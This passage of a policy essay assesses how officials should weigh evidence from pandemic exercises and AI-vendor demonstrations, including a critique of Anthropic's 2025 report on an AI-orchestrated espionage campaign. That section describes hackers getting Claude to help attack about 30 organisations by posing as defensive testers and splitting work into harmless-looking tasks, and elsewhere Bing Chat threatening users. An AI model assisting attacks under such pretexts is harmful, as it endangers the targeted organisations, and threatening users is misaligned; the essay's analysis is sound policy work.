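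Dark Winter may also have been connected with the Iraq War, because its briefings strongly implied that Iraq was behind the smallpox attack. Anyone who remembered the exercise as a reason to suspect Iraq had taken that suspicion from its script. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of biological weapons in Iraq.

There is little evidence about vaccine makers' interests in these exercises. No vaccine maker appears among Dark Winter's main designers or its listed players. A Johnson & Johnson executive played in Event 201, a 2019 exercise, and the company later made a COVID-19 vaccine. Scientific American disclosed that Ken Alibek, a former Soviet weapons scientist who argued for widespread smallpox vaccination, was vice chairman of a company that researched treatments for biological weapons. None of this shows that a company influenced a scenario.

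### Exercise Alice and Exercise Cygnus, 2016

Britain held two exercises in 2016 that were closer to what happened in 2020. The fullest account of them comes from Baroness Hallett, the former judge who chairs the country's public inquiry into the pandemic.

According to Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the Department of Health commissioned Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, to explore a large outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by another coronavirus. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed protective equipment, quarantine in hotels, and South Korea's MERS outbreak the year before, when the authorities had quarantined about 17,000 people. They listed 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation.

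Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. Public Health England, a government agency, ran it for the Department of Health over three days with more than 950 participants. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

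The 22 detailed lessons from Exercise Cygnus covered problems such as too little spare capacity in hospitals and social care. One lesson concerned a plan to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed a great deal of extra support. In spring 2020, English hospitals discharged many patients into care homes, often without testing them for the virus.

The death toll in the Cygnus scenario was also close to the real one. More than 200,000 people in Britain had COVID-19 recorded on their death certificates, but these deaths occurred over several years and despite lockdowns, whereas the scenario was a single wave that nobody tried to stop.

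### Clade X, Crimson Contagion and Event 201

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had a different name when it ran Dark Winter, held Clade X in Washington in May 2018 with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. In the scenario, a group that wants to reduce the world's population releases an engineered virus, and about 150 million people die. The organisers recommended learning to produce new vaccines within months instead of years. This was probably the most useful idea in the exercise, and drug companies achieved it in 2020.

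Crimson Contagion was a functional exercise, so agencies had to carry out parts of their plans. The US Department of Health and Human Services ran it from January to August 2019 with other federal agencies, 12 states and private organisations. In the scenario, tourists bring a new influenza virus home from China, and the first American case appears in Chicago. The organisers projected 110 million infections, 7.7 million people needing hospital care and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

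The draft report, dated October 2019, found that agencies disagreed about who was in charge, that states did not know how to request supplies, and that the country could not make enough masks and ventilators. All three problems returned within six months. The projected death toll was also reasonable, since COVID-19 killed roughly 350,000 Americans in 2020 and more than 1.1 million by spring 2023.

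Event 201 took place in New York on 18 October 2019. The Johns Hopkins centre organised it with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, and Open Philanthropy again helped pay for it. Fifteen people from business, government and public health discussed a fictional new coronavirus that jumps from bats to pigs to people in Brazil and kills 65 million people in 18 months. The organisers recommended that governments and companies keep trade and travel going, expand vaccine production and counter false information.

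### How the six exercises compare with COVID-19

| Exercise | Cause | Spread | Scale | Weak point | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, 2001 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Alice, 2016 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Cygnus, 2016 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | – |
| Clade X, 2018 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | – |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | – |
| Event 201, 2019 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | – |
| Total | 2½ of 6 | 2½ of 6 | 2½ of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 1 |

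As with the cyber exercises, the pandemic simulations' findings about weak points proved far more accurate than the rest. Some findings about weak points deserve little credit, because any exercise with enough patients will run short of hospital beds. British officials had already heard about contact tracing, protective equipment and care homes in Exercise Shipshape in 2003. But findings such as Crimson Contagion's, that states did not know how to request supplies, came from people trying to request them, and could be checked whether or not the imagined virus was realistic.

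Dark Winter gets half a point for scale because its one million American deaths are close to the real number. The match is partly luck, since the scenario had far too few infections and far too high a death rate, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

None of the six exercises rehearsed a national order to stay at home for months. Dark Winter included school closures and limits on gatherings, but its scenario covered only two weeks. Hallett found that no British exercise had tested lockdowns, compulsory social distancing, mass testing or mass contact tracing. Ministers therefore made one of the most expensive decisions of the pandemic without having practised it. The lockdown contributed to a 25 percent fall in Britain's economic output between February and April 2020. Event 201's scenario was also too pessimistic about vaccines. It ruled one out in the first year, but Britain began vaccinating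 people in December 2020.

### Why British planning centred on influenza

Before 2020 the British government planned for new infectious diseases using two "reasonable worst-case scenarios". In the 2019 version, an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people, while any other new disease would infect about 2,000 people and kill 200. The government had based the second scenario on the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease, which Britain had largely escaped.

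Experts across the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest danger, and Hallett agrees that it was and still is. The mistake was to treat influenza as a good enough stand-in for every pandemic. Anyone reading the two scenarios would conclude that a disease other than influenza could not become a national emergency, so officials had little reason to build a testing system for such a disease. SARS and MERS had already shown that a coronavirus could cause serious outbreaks, so Hallett rejects the claim some witnesses made to the inquiry that COVID-19 had been unforeseeable.

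Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning office from 2016 to 2020, replied that nobody can plan for everything and that her office did not have the staff to work through several pandemic scenarios. Additional scenarios do take time, but a second pandemic scenario with a different kind of virus would have taken little compared with a three-day exercise for 950 people.

The exercises could not correct the assumption because they were based on it. Alice simulated a small coronavirus outbreak, and Cygnus simulated a huge influenza outbreak. According to Hallett, nobody in the health department or Public Health England combined the two scenarios and asked how Britain might stop a new disease that spread like the influenza in Cygnus and was as unfamiliar as the coronavirus in Alice.

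### Why the lessons went unused

Nobody took responsibility for the 12 actions that came out of Exercise Alice. Officials never wrote the briefing paper on South Korea or finished the work on quarantine. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils that would have helped people to isolate, first heard of the exercise in autumn 2022.

Cygnus received more attention. Ministers met in February 2017 and set up a board to act on its lessons. They also agreed to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home and taking "more radical measures" against transmission, but the board's work plan included neither idea. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons had still not been fully implemented.

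Oliver Dowden, then a minister, said that preparing to leave the EU had made the government "match fit" for the pandemic, because it had recruited about 15,000 extra staff. These staff may well have helped, and the government also learned more about its supply chains. But the board had already missed its 2018 deadline, and Hallett concludes that it would have finished late anyway. She also blames bureaucracy, high staff turnover and secrecy, and writes that exercise reports had become "an end in themselves".

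Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that learning about Cygnus and the board had reassured him. An exercise that finds serious problems can therefore reassure a minister who assumes that a follow-up programme is fixing them.

Research on whether exercises improve real responses is thin. In 2017, Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed studies of health-emergency exercises and found signs that the exercises improve participants' knowledge and confidence, but little evidence on how organisations later performed in real emergencies. South Korea and Britain offer a rough comparison between a real outbreak and an exercise. After its MERS outbreak, South Korea built up laboratories, isolation beds and testing, and it detected and isolated COVID-19 cases quickly in early 2020. Britain held a tabletop exercise on MERS but built none of this at scale. One pair of countries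 cannot prove much, but a real outbreak probably gives politicians more reason to spend money than an imagined one.

#### The Global Health Security Index

The Global Health Security Index also gave false comfort. The Johns Hopkins centre and two partners published it in October 2019, scoring 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics. The United States ranked first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th, but the United States and Britain later had far higher death rates from COVID-19 than New Zealand.

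The index mostly measured whether a country had plans, laws and laboratories, and could not measure whether leaders would use them well. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, reported in 2023 that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, after allowing for age and for poor counting of deaths. The index may therefore contain some useful information across many countries, even though it was badly wrong about the top two. Hallett suggests that ministers reassured by the ranking should have asked "prepared for what?" The government had prepared for influenza, with a 2011 strategy that it virtually abandoned when COVID-19 arrived.

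### Exercise Pegasus, 2025

Britain's first big pandemic exercise since COVID-19 took place on three days between September and October 2025, with thousands of participants from all four nations. The minister described a scenario in which a new enterovirus emerges on a fictional island, according to parliamentary records republished by Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The three days covered emergence, containment and mitigation, so players could try to stop the disease, unlike in Cygnus.

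The minister said the lessons from this one disease would apply to a range of diseases. Officials had believed the same about lessons from influenza. The claim is safer for some lessons than others, since a confused chain of command would cause trouble in any pandemic, while the right border controls depend on how a virus spreads. The government says it is also planning for other scenarios.

The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, draws on early findings from Pegasus but puts off the full report until winter 2026. The report had apparently not come out by early December. Hallett had recommended publishing such reports within three months of an exercise. The government could answer that Pegasus did not end in 2025, because it had planned a recovery phase for summer 2026. Until the report appears, outsiders can say that Pegasus was better designed than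 Cygnus, but not whether Britain performed any better.

In *Are we ready?* (November 2026), the House of Lords National Resilience Committee called the UK "underprepared" for major crises and said the government seemed complacent. That judgement covers crises from cyberattacks to food shortages, so it is only weak evidence about pandemic planning.

### Three kinds of failure

People often say that an exercise "failed" or that governments "ignored the warnings", but the record contains three different failures.

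Dark Winter's assumption that smallpox would spread tenfold in every round was probably wrong, and Britain's assumption that a new coronavirus would kill about 200 people certainly was. Following such an exercise more closely would have made matters worse. The remedy is to check the main assumptions against history before the exercise begins. Two years before Dark Winter, a National Academies report had already said that smallpox spread mainly to close family members in places where it was not endemic.

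Participants in Exercise Alice correctly identified the need for quarantine plans and more testing, but officials dropped the work. Each action needed someone responsible for it and the money to finish it. A more realistic scenario would not have helped, because participants had already drawn the right lessons. Crimson Contagion is a less clear case, because its draft report was only a few months old when the pandemic began, and no government could have built a mask industry in that time.

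Officials correctly predicted that a severe pandemic could kill hundreds of thousands of people, but that prediction led to a poor policy. In the 2011 strategy, they treated those deaths as largely unavoidable and planned to manage them. After Cygnus, the new board therefore worked on how to choose which patients to treat and how to handle large numbers of bodies, but not on how to slow the disease. Some of that work was useful in 2020. But the same prediction could have supported a plan to prevent infections just as well, and nothing in the exercise showed that managing the deaths was the better choice.

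The prediction behind the American smallpox plan was doubtful, and hardly anyone followed the policy. Spending on smallpox still had an unexpected benefit in 2022, when a vaccine that the US government had helped develop against a smallpox attack protected people from mpox, a related disease. That benefit should not count as a success for Dark Winter's forecast.

### When a scenario resembles what happens next

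Event 201 featured a new coronavirus about two months before doctors in Wuhan identified one. Some people took this as proof of foresight, and others as proof that the organisers had known about the outbreak or planned it. In January 2020 the Johns Hopkins centre replied that it had made no prediction and had said so at the time of the exercise.

The coincidence is less surprising than it looks. After SARS and MERS, a coronavirus was an obvious choice for anyone writing a pandemic scenario, and both diseases were on the World Health Organization's list of research priorities in 2018. Suppose four large pandemic exercises take place worldwide each year, at random times, and one in five features a coronavirus. About 18 percent of three-month periods would then contain a coronavirus exercise. Over five years, the chance of at least one would be 98 percent.

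The Johns Hopkins centre had also rehearsed more than one kind of outbreak. Dark Winter featured a smallpox attack, Clade X an engineered virus and Event 201 a natural coronavirus. If a group had released an engineered virus in 2020, people would now be praising Clade X instead of Event 201. An organiser who runs enough different scenarios will eventually match a real event, even without knowing which one is coming.

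Event 201 did poorly on details that a well-informed person could not easily have guessed, which is where real foresight would show. Its scenario had 65 million deaths, more than four times the roughly 15 million excess deaths that the World Health Organization estimated for 2020 and 2021, and it was wrong about the vaccine.

The same reasoning will apply if an AI-enabled attack resembles a scenario that a company or think tank has shown to legislators. Before treating the organiser as a reliable forecaster, officials should ask for its other scenarios and count how many came true.

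## Deciding what the evidence justifies, and asking for better

An official who has settled on a probability still has to decide what to do about it. A small chance of serious harm can justify a cheap precaution, while near-certainty does not justify an expensive policy that would hardly reduce the harm. The same rule covers both cases. Act when

*probability of the claim × harm if it is true × share of that harm the policy would prevent > cost of the policy*

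The harm is the extra damage people would suffer if the claim were true. The cost includes public money and whatever people give up under the policy, such as useful research.

### Three policies and two probabilities

An official who has seen the vendor's AI system break into a network once should put the chance that the system is strong at 75 percent if the vendor announced a single attempt, but at 28 percent if the vendor could have made 20 attempts in private. Suppose a strong system would let criminals do an extra $10 billion of damage over five years. That figure and the costs below are invented.

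| Policy | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Break-even probability | Expected benefit at 28% | Expected benefit at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching fund and incident reporting | $30 million | 10% | 3% | $280 million | $750 million |
| Giving agencies the system for defence | $500 million | 20% | 25% | $560 million | $1.5 billion |
| Licensing, with a ban on open models | $2.5 billion | 50% | 50% | $1.4 billion | $3.75 billion |

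The break-even probability is the policy's cost divided by the harm it would prevent if the claim were true. For licensing, that is $2.5 billion divided by $5 billion, or 50%.

The patching fund is worth its cost at either probability, so a committee considering only the fund need not settle how many attempts the vendor made. The fund would also prevent some ordinary attacks even if the AI system turned out to be weak, a benefit the table leaves out. The licensing decision depends on the number of attempts, because licensing loses $1.1 billion on average at 28 percent and gains $1.25 billion at 75 percent.

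Giving agencies the system is barely worth the money at 28 percent, and it would not be if the system prevented 17 percent of the harm instead of 20. A trial in one agency would help. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, treats a pilot as a limited payment for learning that leaves the larger decision open. After the Mythos demonstration, a House committee aide said agencies urgently needed such models. One agency could have run Mythos alongside its existing models and counted the flaws each found that staff then fixed.

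A demonstration supplies evidence only about the first number in the rule, the probability that the claim is true. If criminals could easily switch to foreign open models, so that the ban prevented 20 percent of the harm, it would cost more than it saved even if the claim were certainly true. But if the harm were $100 billion, licensing would break even at a probability of 5 percent, and an official who put the probability at 28 percent should support it. People who seem to be arguing about a demonstration may actually disagree about one of these other numbers.

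### When to pay for a test first

*Metis AI* (2026) summarises two well-known results from economics on decisions that are hard to undo. Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when better information may arrive. Dixit and Pindyck argued in 1994 that an irreversible commitment should therefore have to meet a higher standard.

This argument can favour either side of the dispute over open models. A ban may be hard to undo if developers move abroad, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Joshua Gans makes a related point in a study described in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*. Some harms are hard to assess until people use the technology, so slowing it down may not help. That reasoning is much weaker if nobody can reverse the rollout. A short delay before release can keep both options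 open.

Suppose an independent test would give a positive result 90 percent of the time if the system is strong and 10 percent of the time if it is weak. An official who sees a 28 percent chance that the system is strong would raise that estimate to 78 percent after a positive result and lower it to 4 percent after a negative one. The official would adopt licensing only after a positive result, which has a 32 percent chance. On average, waiting for the test is worth $450 million more than deciding now, before subtracting the cost of the test.

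A six-month delay also means the policy can't prevent the damage done in that time, which is a tenth of the total if the damage builds up evenly over five years. The table shows the gain from testing first, assuming that licensing costs the same whenever it starts.

| Time the test takes | Gain for an official at 28% | Gain for an official at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $450 million | $375 million |
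| Six months | $324 million | $38 million |
| One year | $198 million | A loss of $300 million |

The official who puts the probability at 28 percent should pay for the test even if it takes a year. The official who puts it at 75 percent should pay for the test only if it is quick, because the policy is probably needed and each month without it is expensive. Neither should delay the patching fund, since even a negative result would leave both estimates above 3 percent, the point at which the fund pays for itself.

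Damage may not build up evenly. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that when a risk spreads exponentially, delay can be orders of magnitude worse than acting early. Waiting also helps only if somebody runs the test and then makes a decision. If a committee postpones a bill "until we know more" but commissions no work, the delay adds risk without producing any information.

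### The case against demanding proof

Vendors often see a danger first because they have the models and the records of how people use them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that officials who insist on strong evidence before acting may never get it. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory. A record without disasters can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. The tobacco industry spent years calling for more research while people went on smoking.

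Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules now, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. Their 15 suggestions include registering advanced models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

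Casper and colleagues criticize, among other work, a 2024 statement published by Stanford RegLab, in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 had industry ties that the statement did not disclose. Their complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not make the statement wrong. A reporting rule is also hardly a highly committal policy, so the two groups disagree less than the titles of their publications suggest.

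Casper and colleagues' case is weakest on cost. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible" without measuring it, and independent risk assessments would cost much more than a registration form. Officials can check whether a requirement is worthwhile by putting a cost estimate into the decision rule. With the invented figures above, a process rule that prevented only 2 percent of the harm would be worth up to $56 million at a probability of 28 percent.

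### The espionage report of November 2025

The opposite worry is that companies use alarming reports to get the rules they want. It came up sharply after Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on 13 November 2025. According to the report, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a handful. The hackers told Claude they were security professionals doing defensive tests, and split the work into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people approving the main steps.

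This report led Senator Chris Murphy to call for tougher regulation and Yann LeCun to object that the real aim was to shut out open models. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," LeCun told Murphy in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*.

Neither reaction is much evidence about the report. Murphy had already argued for regulation in June, according to Axios' *Murphy without AI regulation US loses* (2025), so he would probably have welcomed almost any report of this kind. David Sacks had made LeCun's charge of regulatory capture a month before the report came out (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). LeCun's employer at the time, Meta, gave away open models, but his view does not simply follow Meta's interests, since in 2026 he also criticised American limits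 on the distribution of Anthropic's most advanced models, according to TechCentral.ie.

The criticisms from security specialists are more useful. Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise (technical traces that would help other victims recognise the same attacker) and that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same point about the missing traces. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that another researcher called the affair a "marketing stunt". Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but noted that nobody outside the company knew how often people had intervened or what standard tools could have done.

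Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered some of this in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the company had shared the traces privately with partners. He also said that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. The 80 to 90 percent figure therefore depends heavily on which work is counted.

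The parts of the report deserve different weights.

- **Hackers used Claude in real attacks.** This is very likely true. Anthropic had the logs, notified the victims and the authorities, and would have risked a great deal by inventing it.
- **Claude made serious mistakes.** This is also easy to believe, because the admission that Claude invented passwords does nothing to advertise the product.
- **The Chinese government was behind it.** Anthropic was confident, citing working hours, holidays and network evidence, but it kept some of its reasons private and outsiders could not check them.
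- **Less skilled groups could now do the same.** The report says only that they "potentially" could. A well-resourced group carried out this attack, so the case itself is weak evidence about amateurs.

Anthropic also misstated the speed of the attack in its public summary, first giving it as thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

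#### What Congress did with it

Two weeks later, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Dario Amodei to testify, in a letter saying that the incident "demonstrates" what a capable state-sponsored group can now do. That is a reasonable reading, but 11 of the letter's 12 footnotes appear to cite Anthropic's own report. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, went further and described "nearly an entire cyber operation with minimal human involvement", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*. The headline on the committee's own announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), was worded more cautiously and called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

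Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, called the case "one data point on a trendline" when he testified on 17 December (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said that the hackers had used no fundamentally new techniques and that most of the attempted break-ins had failed. His estimate that one operator with Claude had done the work of ten people was preliminary.

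Graham asked for government testing of models, better sharing of information about threats, and more help for defenders. The case best supports information sharing, since other companies could have used the traces to look for the same hackers. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China because of what it might build later. The case gives little direct support for this, because the hackers misused an American model and did not need one built in China.

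None of his three main requests was a ban on open models, so LeCun's charge fits them poorly. It is stronger against what came later. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain when officials scrutinise open ones. Amodei replies that a developer cannot withdraw an open model or update its safeguards after release. The espionage case partly supports both sides. Anthropic could ban the hackers' accounts, which nobody could have done with a downloaded model, but its safeguards had not stopped them from starting.

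British and American agencies reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026, which supports Anthropic's warning about the trend but does not settle the disputed details. A legislator who in 2025 had treated Anthropic's report as good evidence for incident reporting but weak evidence for licensing would have had no reason to regret that judgment.

### When companies keep quiet

Regulatory capture can work through reassurance as well as alarm. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. A company can also submit nothing. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Casper and colleagues write that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published an account of their causes.

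Lawyers can make this worse. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer describes a possible danger in an email, an opposing lawyer may later show it to a jury. A company that follows such advice may have no record of a risk for anyone to find. Murphy also complained that AI executives had embraced regulation in his office and then backed away from it once President Trump returned to power.

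An official who discounts alarming reports but assumes that silence means nothing went wrong will underestimate the risk. Compulsory incident reporting helps because the company no longer chooses which incidents officials hear about.

### Generating better evidence

Bommasani and a larger group of researchers made more specific proposals in 2025, this time disclosing many of their industry ties. They want governments to encourage testing before release, with the testers stating who paid them, how much access they had and whether they could publish unfavourable results. They would also require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, track harms after release, and give legal protection to outside researchers acting in good faith. They would strengthen defences that are already weak without waiting to learn how much AI adds to the danger. The patching fund in the example is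 one such policy.

They also suggest if-then rules, which set the response before the evidence arrives. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear may still agree on what to do if it does. A committee might decide to consider licensing if an independent tester's system breaks into at least ten of 20 networks chosen by someone else. Setting the number in advance makes it harder for a vendor or a committee member to change it after a frightening demonstration.

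The Frontier Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the government suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Someone would still have to decide what evidence shows such a risk. In August, five senators complained in a letter about the administration's "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

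### Terms to set before an event

Officials have the most influence over a demonstration or exercise before they agree to attend. They can ask for eight things.

| Term | What it costs | What a vendor may reasonably refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the claim | An hour or two of staff time | To defend a claim it never made |
| Fix the number of attempts | A longer event, and perhaps a public failure | To run a 20-hour attack live, if staff can watch a recording being made |
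| Let an outsider choose the target | A specialist's fee and some weeks | To attack a real network |
| Report every run | Time to prepare the logs | To publish working attack code |
| Include a baseline | Anything from an afternoon to a full trial | To pay for a full trial |
| Disclose funding | A form | To name customers it has promised not to name |
| Record dissent | Some candour in the discussion | To identify junior staff |
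| Score predictions later | Someone to keep the list for years | To reveal release dates |

Staff can borrow pre-registration from medicine and psychology, where researchers file their plan before they collect data, to cover the claim, the attempts and the reporting. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts the method for AI tests. Evaluators record their goals, design and plan first, and can change them later if they document the change and the reason. The paper suggests that the protocol could serve as the requirements in an evaluation contract. For chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what a company's report should disclose. People from AI companies helped develop it, so a vendor would find it hard to call the standard unreasonable.

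A vendor can still rehearse repeatedly before registering a plan, so an outsider should choose the target and keep it secret until the day of the demonstration. The industry already accepts part of this principle, since the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to separate the people who assess a model from those who develop it. The outsider can use existing tests, and NAAIMES (2026), an international network concerned with testing advanced AI, provides guidance for new evaluators running them.

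Vendors often have good reasons to keep details secret, but policymakers can usually get useful evidence anyway. Anthropic had a fair reason not to publish everything about the 2025 attacks, because hackers also read such reports. But it could have told the committee how often people stepped in and how many of Claude's findings were false, since neither figure would help anyone break into a network. The committee could also have asked a partner that received the traces whether they matched anything in the partner's own records.

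A vendor has much less excuse for refusing to say how many attempts it made or who funds it. The existing House form is a start on funding, but officials should check what it covers. It asks witnesses about federal grants and contracts from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing's subject. Graham (2025) described his subject as AI-enabled cyber threats and the espionage campaign, and reported no federal money for it. Anthropic had a Defense Department award of up to $200 million at the time. The answer may well have been correct, but a member who read only the form would not have learned that the company did business with the government. For a vendor event, staff can ask the vendor to list all its government contracts.

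Recording dissent matters most for tabletop exercises, where a report of what "participants agreed" can hide the fact that a few of them thought the scenario was absurd. Organisers can collect written objections before the discussion ends and publish them without names.

Predictions need a date, a probability and an outcome that somebody can check. In his written testimony, Graham suggested that AI might amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" around the end of 2026, which nobody could show to be wrong. A vendor could instead give an 80 percent chance that a model will complete a named test under stated conditions by a given date.

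Staff can then use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A vendor that said 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event occurred and 0.64 if it did not, while someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. A committee can learn very little from one prediction, but after about 20 it would begin to see whether a vendor tends to exaggerate. It should ask for reassuring predictions, such as how often safeguards will fail, as well as alarming ones.
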